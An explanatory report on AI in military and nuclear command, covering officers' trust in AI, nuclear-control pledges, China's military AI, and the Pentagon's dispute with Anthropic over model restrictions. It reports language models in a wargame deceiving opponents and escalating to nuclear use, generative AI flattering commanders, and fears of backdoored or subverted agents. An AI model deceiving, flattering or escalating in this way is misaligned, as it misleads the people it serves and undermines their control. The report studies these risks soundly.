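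When Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities, they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and accepted more misidentified targets, particularly if the system helped the mission succeed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines trust in AI for strategic decisions. According to Kahn and colleagues, this line of research shows that military respondents trust AI in theory but have conservative views about its proper use and oversight.

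### From answers to decisions

Distrust restrains automation only if the people who feel it can act on it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that an officer can authorise an AI system without trusting it. An officer in combat may have orders to use the system, or nothing better available. Those who buy weapons may have other concerns. In a discussion at the Hoover Institution, Schneider said service identity, meaning how the Army, Navy and Air Force see themselves and expect to fight, is the main reason the American military chooses crewed or uncrewed technology. An air force that thinks of itself as a community of pilots could resist drones even if it believed they were loyal.

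Wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do, because players have to argue with colleagues and agree on a plan. One player in the nuclear game reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for wanting to use nuclear weapons. But the game let a cabinet adopt an automatic launch system in an afternoon. A real government would need years to build one, mostly in peacetime, when the danger would seem more remote and engineers, lawyers and generals could object. The game is therefore better evidence of what frightened leaders might want in a crisis than of what systems they would have ready. A leader can, however, order pre-delegation in minutes, as Saddam Hussein apparently did in the days before a war. Games played by AI models cannot establish what human leaders fear, and commentators have interpreted those games in opposite ways, according to War on the Rocks.

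Military culture can also make people comfortable with giving up control. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier. The computer flies the launch more safely than they can, and the flight manual tells them to try to "remain out of the loop" while monitoring it. Kahn argues that simply putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that training and testing matter more.

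The US Air Force is trying to build similar trust in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported in September that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, recommended simulations and exercises for crews who will work with semi-autonomous drone aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). These measures mostly help people who doubt that the technology works or do not yet know how to use it. Strict permissions could also limit the damage from a subverted agent.

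Experts in *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) say the military must work out how to combat fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. If human approval proves too slow against them, Air Force commanders will have a reason to loosen control over their own agents, whether or not airmen trust them.

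## Pledges to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in scope, and none gives other countries a way to check compliance.

### What each government promised

In the Nuclear Posture Review, its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised that a person would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had made this official policy before.

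In a joint paper that year, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action. They described this as long-standing policy, and the paper never mentions AI, as John Shanahan pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for using AI in intelligence.

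The word "informing" makes the 2022 promises fairly broad. A president relies on warnings and assessments to decide, so a person must have some part in any that are critical. But the statements do not define "critical", and a person can have a part in an assessment that a computer mostly wrote.

President Biden and President Xi made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". It covers the decision but not the information used to make it. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. He still counted that as a win in arms control diplomacy with China.

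In December 2024, Congress made it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It listed three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checks that a message from the command authorities is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section does not ban any particular system.

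The United States was less willing to address nuclear weapons in its wider diplomacy on AI. The State Department drafted a declaration on military AI for other governments to join. The first version recommended human control over nuclear decisions as a best practice, but Shanahan found that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### The vote at the United Nations

In 2025 Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025) demands human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. The resolution is not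 legally binding.

The vote on the resolution was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. The United Nations listed the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) found that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, and China apparently abstained. The resolution took note of promises that the United States, China, Britain and France had already made, but none of the four voted for it.

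This is probably partly because the resolution called for more than they had promised. A government that promises human control over the decision to launch can still automate its sensors, message routing and much of its planning, but a promise of human control over the whole command system might not allow that. The resolution also called for published policies and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

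The Trump administration had a broader objection to UN rules on AI. It also voted against a companion resolution on military AI, although the United States had supported a similar one in 2024. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation warned the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection did not concern nuclear weapons and would apply to almost any UN text on AI.

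Member states voted separately on a paragraph about the "inherent technical limitations" of AI. It lists malfunction, exploitation, intrusion, bias and hallucination as problems that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The paragraph passed by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, which was 14 fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole received. This part of the text was the closest to the fear of subversion, but some governments may have withheld support because they thought it one-sided. Australia, which supported the resolution, said it should have paid more attention to what AI could do for nuclear safety.

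ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) called the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The divide remained a year later. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called at a conference for nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

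### Russia and the Trump administration

The Assembly could cite a promise from each of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states except Russia. At the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate said it would vote against the resolution because nuclear AI should not be separated from the wider military balance and should be discussed mainly by the states with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" and "human control" mean.

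The delegate did not argue that a machine should ever decide to launch, and his point about definitions has some merit. If Perimeter's crew had to launch whenever three conditions held, one government might call that human control and another might not. Russia's claims of human control over Perimeter and the Poseidon underwater vehicle concern only those two systems, whereas the other four governments made a general promise about future decisions.

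The second Trump administration's position is less clear. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton testified to a Senate subcommittee that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Cotton then headed Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. His statement is close to the 2022 promise, but it came from a general, not the White House.

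Britain and France also voted against the UN resolution, so the US vote against it does not amount to withdrawing the promise. Section 1638 also stayed in force when the presidency changed hands. But Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that it remained to be seen whether the current administration or a later one would follow through on what Biden and Xi had affirmed. The pledge seems to still stand, but without a clear endorsement from the new president.

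### What AI may still do

Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that it was "profoundly wrong" to summarise American policy as no AI in nuclear command, as people sometimes do. He wants AI throughout the command system, especially in early warning, with only the decision to use the weapons reserved for the president. Cotton told the Senate that Strategic Command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making".

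Vaddi described how AI might help a president. It could detect an incoming attack sooner and combine reports from many sensors, which might give the president a few more minutes to decide whether to respond or wait. During a nuclear war, it could track which targets had already been destroyed and suggest which ones no longer mattered. Better tracking of mobile missile launchers might also let a planner use one weapon for a target instead of two or three.

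The pledges allow all of this, and some of it could make nuclear war less likely. But the president's decision would then depend heavily on the software's output, as the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the British Tornado did in 2003.

A government can lose much of the protection that human checks provide without breaking its pledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system reports a false attack once every ten years, and that the officers who check its reports catch 99% of the false ones. A false alarm would then reach the president as a confirmed attack about once in 1,000 years. If years of good performance by the system made the officers less careful, so that they caught only 90%, this would happen about once a century, even with the same number of officers checking.

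Shanahan worried more about AI outside the nuclear command system, where the pledges barely apply. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence programs feed into them. An error could pass from one model to the next, and the officials who read the final product might not know that AI had shaped it. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to draft an assessment of an enemy's intentions, and planners might later rely on it when preparing nuclear options. Shanahan wanted national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to such work.

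Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, unless Cotton meant supporting tools that Shanahan would have put outside the formal procedures. If two American generals can differ on what counts as part of those procedures, other governments will find it even harder to judge whether the United States is keeping its promise.

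AI could also put pressure on leaders who do not use it. If AI let one country reliably find another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Its leaders would then have more reason to strike first or to automate their response. The pledges do not restrict this use of AI, since finding submarines is not a decision to launch.

The pledges are also vague about what happens after a war has begun. The American pledge covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. McGuire thought the first decision clearly had to be a president's, but that once nuclear weapons had been launched, leaders would delegate decisions and AI would probably make many of them. Vaddi imagined a president approving an entire attack plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find their targets. The United States has no nuclear weapons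 that work this way, but he thought people might see benefits in them in 30 years.

### The reasons officials gave

Fear of accidents is the best documented reason for the American promise. According to Vaddi, the promise appears in the 2022 review in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation. McGuire gave a more basic reason. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and he thought a human had to make a decision with such unpredictable consequences. Cotton spoke of authority and accountability. Australia's delegate said human judgement and conscience should constrain any decision to use nuclear weapons.

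None of these reasons depends on a machine being disloyal. Even accountability matters just as much when a program makes a mistake or does exactly what its designers intended.

Diplomacy was another motive for the American pledge, which made it easier to ask China for a similar one. American officials spent about two years trying to get that statement from China, whose government has its own reasons for keeping tight control of its army. McGuire said that drawing China into such a commitment was part of the plan, and that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

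Hacking and disobedience appear more often in the arguments of people not speaking for a nuclear-armed government. The UN resolution, which names exploitation and intrusion, came from Mexico, and every nuclear-armed state declined to support it. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, gave mostly other reasons, warning that AI could leave leaders less time to calm a crisis and could build bias and disinformation into military responses (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Disinformation is a form of interference if an enemy plants it to mislead the software. Klare mentions former military officials who feared that false or corrupted data could distort nuclear decisions.

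Shanahan discussed disloyalty more fully than any of the officials. He warned that an enemy could manipulate models, or use faked recordings and tailored disinformation to distort strategic warning. He also worried that AI agents might behave in ways nobody had programmed, and thought that stopping an agent from doing forbidden things would be much harder than directing it towards a task. He quoted Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who expected complex new technologies to produce "accidents, emergent effects, and sabotage", of which only accidents are ordinary malfunctions. But Shanahan wrote this in retirement, three years after the American promise, so his article is poor evidence of why the government made it.

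Section 1638 is the best evidence that fear of subversion affected an official text. Congress specifically wanted to protect the checks on messages from the command authorities, where the obvious danger is that a crew mistakes a forged order for a real one. But the section also covers ordinary weapon malfunctions.

### Did the promises cost anything?

A pledge is weak evidence of restraint if the government never wanted to do what it gave up. McGuire's account suggests this was true of the American pledge. In 2021 a government commission on AI recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and McGuire suggested adopting the idea. He recalled Pentagon officials reacting with "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" He thought the pledge got into the review almost because they had more important things to argue about.

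This is one participant's memory, but it fits the rest of the record. Britain, France and the United States presented the 2022 wording as existing policy. Shanahan described automated launch authority as relatively easy to prohibit and was much more concerned about uses of AI that governments do want. The governments that had made the promises did not vote for the broader UN resolution.

The objection is weaker for a country that fears a decapitation strike. The Soviet official Oleg Belyakov proposed fully automatic retaliation in 1985, and the survey experiment with British citizens and politicians suggested that automated nuclear threats might give a country some advantage. One view in ChinaTalk's discussion was that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. If that is right, Russia would give up more by making the promise than the other countries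 did, and it is the one that has not made it. However, Russia's stated objections were about definitions and the forum, and it also opposes UN initiatives unrelated to automation.

The promises demanded little of the governments that made them, but they may restrain later governments more. A later president who wanted to automate launch would have to abandon a public commitment, and officials who opposed the idea could cite it. Attitudes have also changed quickly. McGuire said that a danger that seemed odd to the Pentagon in 2021 was now one that everyone thought about daily. But a government could automate in secret, and the promises would not help anyone find out.

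### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

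At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing badly. They also deceived their opponents by announcing one thing and doing another. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other models, but won three quarters of those with a fixed end.

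These results are a good reason not to give such a model authority to launch. They are much weaker evidence that AI is more aggressive than people. Payne did not run the same crises with human players, and the rules may have encouraged escalation by offering so many ways to escalate. Few of the human teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame used nuclear weapons, but its scenario and rules were different. Twenty-one games between three models are also a small sample, and newer models or different instructions might produce different results.

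No government has proposed replacing the president with a chatbot, so the more relevant danger is that a model would recommend escalation to a leader with little time to question it. Payne's games did not test this, because the models played against each other with no person involved. The games did not test loyalty either. A model that fired a nuclear weapon usually did so to win for the country it had been told to lead, and its owner would have had reason to fear its judgement even if it obeyed every order.

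## China: party control of the army and military AI

In 2024 Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi has since removed most of the generals who would help him carry out such a decision. Scholars have predicted that a ruler who distrusts his officers this much might welcome machines that take over their work, but also that he might distrust the machines.

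### How the party keeps hold of the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, serves the Communist Party rather than the state. The party runs it through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and the Chairman Responsibility System gives him the final say. In most units a political commissar has the same standing as the commander. The commander leads in battle, while the commissar handles political education, personnel and discipline. They make important decisions together through the unit's party committee.

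Sharing command makes it harder for one disloyal officer to turn a unit against the party. Suppose, for illustration, a commander and a commissar each have a 1% chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that both are disloyal is 1 in 10,000. But if a disloyal commander has a 20% chance of getting a disloyal commissar from his own circle, the chance rises to 1 in 500. This hypothetical example shows why the party worries so much about officers who promote their friends.

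That was one of the charges against Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The defence ministry announced an investigation of both men in January 2026, and the party leadership expelled them in September. According to *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), by the official news agency Xinhua, investigators found that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken bribes for promotions. An editorial in the PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, accused them of undermining the party's "absolute leadership over the military".

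Zhang was the son of a close friend of Xi's father, and observers had long considered him Xi's closest military ally (The Straits Times, *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). The published charges do not mention a coup. Some analysts think Zhang and Liu clashed with Xi over how fast the army could modernise (Lim, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026).

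The party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at a meeting in October. It removed 34 members and alternates. Sixteen of those listed in 星島日報's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026), including Zhang and Liu, appear to be military figures. Only two of the commission's seven seats are now filled, by Xi and by Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo at the October meeting, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

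Lim had pointed out in August that Xi could fill the empty seats at a single such meeting, but Xi apparently filled none in October. James Char, a security scholar in Singapore, had told The Straits Times that he did not expect new members before the party congress in late 2027. Xi seems willing to run the army for years without a full high command, which suggests that he worries more about appointing the wrong generals than about leaving seats empty.

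### Warheads kept apart from missiles

The party has also relied on physical separation. In an article written around 2020 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson described how China kept its nuclear warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. He found no sign that China had given commanders advance permission to launch if a first strike killed the leadership.

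Storing warheads apart from missiles protects against disloyal crews without any code or computer, as it did in the early Soviet missile force. To fire without permission, someone would have to win over the missile crew, the guards at the warhead depot and the people who move warheads from the depot to the missiles. This arrangement also slows a response, and an enemy could prevent one entirely by destroying the depots or the roads.

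Missiles on a patrolling submarine must already carry their warheads, and so must silo missiles meant to launch before an enemy warhead lands. China has built missile submarines and large fields of silos. The Pentagon has reported for several years that the submarines make deterrent patrols and that China is working towards launching on warning. If the Pentagon is right, the party has to give up the physical separation of warheads and missiles for part of its force and control those weapons by other means.

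China's leadership could choose crews more carefully and rely on the commissar who sails with each submarine captain. It could also fit coded locks, or build equipment that lets it block or launch missiles directly. These technical controls would replace the safeguard that distance used to provide, but a person would still decide whether to fire. China has not said publicly which it has chosen. The early purges centred on corruption in the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, so the leadership has an unusually good reason to want some technical check on its crews.

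### Machines that cannot plot

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control of them, and that this might especially attract a regime that feared a coup or other interference by its military elite. Automation might also appeal to such a regime because a program, unlike an officer, cannot join a clique or sell promotions.

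Johnson applied the argument to China, North Korea and Pakistan. He expected authoritarian governments to see more merit in automation and worry less about its risks, particularly if they already had centralised command and doubted that their weapons would survive an attack. He expected democracies to be more reluctant because of their launch procedures, accountability and stable relations between soldiers and civilians. Chris McGuire, the former American official, explained Russia's Perimeter system similarly on ChinaTalk, saying that Russian leaders did not trust their people to use the weapon.

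Horowitz and colleagues also argued that countries would accept riskier automation if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. China has had that fear for decades, because its arsenal was small and the American one was large. So if China automated part of its nuclear command, it would be hard to tell whether Xi was protecting himself from his generals or from the United States.

The same distrust could also have the opposite effect. A ruler who purges generals for building their own power might also refuse software that makes decisions far from him or that his staff cannot inspect. Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military, told The Washington Times (2025) that the equal standing of commissars and commanders may hinder rapid decisions with AI. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, similarly thought that centralised decision-making might stop the PLA from making good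 use of AI advice. Both were describing procedures that may be too slow for the technology, which would hold back automation even if Xi did not fear it.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different machines. A network that carries an order from Beijing straight to a missile strengthens central control, while a swarm of drones that chooses its own targets after losing contact weakens it, so a distrustful ruler could sensibly want the network and refuse the swarm. The ruler would still have to trust the few people who maintain the network, since they could use it in a coup.

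### What officials and officers have written

China's official position is that people must stay in charge of military AI. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, called for human control of all relevant weapon systems "to avoid technological runaway" (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). The word "runaway" comes closer to expressing a fear of disobedient machines than anything in the nuclear-armed governments' pledges. But Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and he had good reason to make the United States look reckless.

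The PLA Daily prints far more on the subject. It is the commission's newspaper, so everything in it has official permission, but a signed article is an individual's argument. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng published there in January 2025, speculates about war with human-level AI and is not doctrine. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), another contributor wrote on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI could not replace human decisions in battle because it lacks self-awareness. Liu (2026) reported that by April 2026, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a commentary in the paper urged the army to adopt AI faster.

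Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly gave human commanders the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share containing this promise rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim took the higher count as a sign that the army was making the promise more and more often, but most of the increase came from growth in the number of articles mentioning AI.

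Their main reason was that only a human commander can bear the risks of war and take responsibility for the result. Arguments in terms of battle and command outnumbered arguments in terms of party control by well over 20 to one. A writer who feared that an enemy might subvert the machine, or that it might escape the party's control, would probably have argued differently.

Lim warned against taking this language at face value, since an officer who defends the commander's final say is also defending his own profession against both algorithms and political commissars. The newspaper does not mention replacing officers, but Xi could still have such a plan, since he would be unlikely to announce it in a paper his officers read.

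Chinese defence specialists have been franker about the technology's weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that many had misgivings about using AI that was not trustworthy enough. They feared that it could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or start a war. They also doubted that the PLA could secure its networks or keep its communications working in a major conflict, and complained about its data, sensors, testing and standards. The concern about network security is partly about subversion, but most of the problems they raised were ordinary engineering ones.

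### What the army has tried to buy

Procurement records are a useful check on the newspaper because the PLA spends money on what it requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA was looking for software to predict political unrest, combine reports from many sensors, find submarines and suggest plans to commanders. The paper concludes that the PLA may be particularly interested in AI advice because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills.

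The three researchers put this more strongly in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an article for *Foreign Affairs*. They wrote that China's leaders do not trust the army's chain of command, and that the PLA may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". This is only weak evidence for the prediction that distrustful rulers prefer machines, because the distrust they describe concerns ability rather than loyalty. China last fought a war in 1979, and a government with loyal but untested officers would have much the same reason to buy software that advises them. Horowitz and colleagues were writing about a regime that feared its officers would turn on it.

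Lim attributes both the purges and the AI programme to Xi's distrust of his commanders. That may be right, since purging officers suspected of disloyalty also removes their experience and leaves the army in greater need of help from AI. But the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied predate Zhang's fall, and the United States has been buying similar systems without purging its generals on this scale.

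A few requests would suit a ruler who wants central control. One was for a way to direct more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Such a system would let one headquarters do work that otherwise falls to many local officers, though any air force with large numbers of drones would want it too. Others were for tools to monitor mobile phones and score people by the risky websites and apps they used. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians. If they were soldiers, the army was looking for AI to do part of the commissar's job. That may appeal to a suspicious ruler more than replacing officers does.

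The records show what the PLA requested, not always what it received. Many of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for trials. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted ones. These weapons exist, but a parade cannot show how much they can do without an operator. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* found that Chinese military researchers regard AI-enabled battlefield command as the next step, but a distant one.

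### Frightened officers and bad data

Purges may also make military AI less reliable. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear. Software that advises commanders on readiness, supplies or personnel depends on those reports, so it will repeat their errors and make them seem objective. A ruler who automates because he distrusts his officers may therefore still depend on what they tell him.

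The leadership evidently knows that units exaggerate. Lim notes that disciplinary rules from late 2025 forbid them to invent training results or pretend to be ready for war. The number of PLA Daily articles mentioning data fabrication rose from six in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. The newspaper also printed 71 articles on AI and data quality in those six months, almost as many as in all of 2025. Lim found none that linked the fear created by the purges to the data that military AI would use. The newspaper's writers may not see the link, or they may think it unwise to blame Xi's campaign in print.

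False readiness reports would have little effect on a program that looks for ships in satellite images, so an army with dishonest officers can automate targeting more safely than planning. Such reports would also mislead a human staff, and software that compares them with fuel use or satellite images might catch some lies. Lim does not identify a Chinese system that has failed because of false reports, so the argument remains a plausible prediction.

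Software that flatters its users could add to the distortion. According to the South China Morning Post, a June 2026 PLA Daily article warned that generative AI tends to agree with its users and could confirm a commander's existing choice by playing down the alternatives. This is especially risky for a general whose subordinates are already nervous about disagreeing with him.

### Foreign chips

Chinese officials have been more open about the fear that a foreign supplier could keep hidden control of its products. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The suspicion had some basis, because American politicians had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. But the summons also suited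 the Chinese government, which was in a trade dispute with the United States and wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

In the following months, officials responded to the suspected danger by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20 and pushing them towards domestic alternatives. They did not tell anyone to use less AI or to put more people in charge of it. The case concerned commercial chips, so it is only indirect evidence about the army.

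The army's requests from 2023 and 2024 suggest that it wanted AI badly enough to accept foreign parts. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that it was seeking advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and that it wanted to use language models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had trained them on American hardware. It also asked for AI tools to detect backdoors, which could let it go on automating with suspect components if the tools found nothing.

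Buying from Chinese companies is not enough to reassure a government that also distrusts its own contractors. The purges have reached the defence industry and military research organisations, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026). Most known accusations in the wider purge concern corruption and political loyalty, and no one has publicly alleged that a Chinese company hid a backdoor in a weapon. But a manager willing to fake a test result for money could also hide a security flaw.

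### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders know least about nuclear command, where the two predictions differ most. The procurement requests exclude classified projects, and Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they used are no longer online. NBR judged that outsiders cannot measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. The PLA Daily prints only what the commission permits, and there is no Chinese equivalent of the declassified minutes that record Eisenhower's concern about torpedoes.

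There is modest evidence that distrust of officers is pushing China towards AI advice and central control, though leaders seem to doubt mainly the officers' competence. There is almost no evidence that fear of disloyal AI has held China back from automating command. Xi has dealt with doubts about loyalty mostly by replacing people, which is faster than building a command system.

Outsiders would struggle to tell a secret programme to automate nuclear command from no programme at all. Automated retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but a ruler who automates to guard against his own generals has good reason to keep the details from them, and so from everyone else.

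## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic over control of a military model

In 2025 Chinese officials suspected Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips and steered companies towards domestic ones. In March 2026 the Pentagon made a similar accusation against an American supplier, Anthropic. American forces were already using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and a senior official warned that the company might disable or alter it during an operation. American officials have rarely expressed the fear of a disloyal system so plainly.

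### Two restrictions

The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). From March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, which it obtained through Anthropic's partners. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Anthropic gained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

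Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. For two years the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk.

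The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

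"Any lawful use" can include weapons that select and engage targets without further human input, because Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them. Anthropic's ban was therefore stricter than American policy. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive, and a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have no say in the change.

Yet the Pentagon denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). If Parnell was right, the dispute was more about who could restrict the military's use of Claude than about how the military would use it.

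### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers whose products someone might use to sabotage or degrade government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

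Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

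The supply-chain risk label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Lawfare, a legal website, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025.

### What officials feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had led the negotiations, made the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. The memorandum combined several fears, and the government's lawyers later added to them.

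The most dramatic claim was that Anthropic would interfere during a war. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. As evidence, he cited a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad.

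Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) connects the second incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Media reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its model's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

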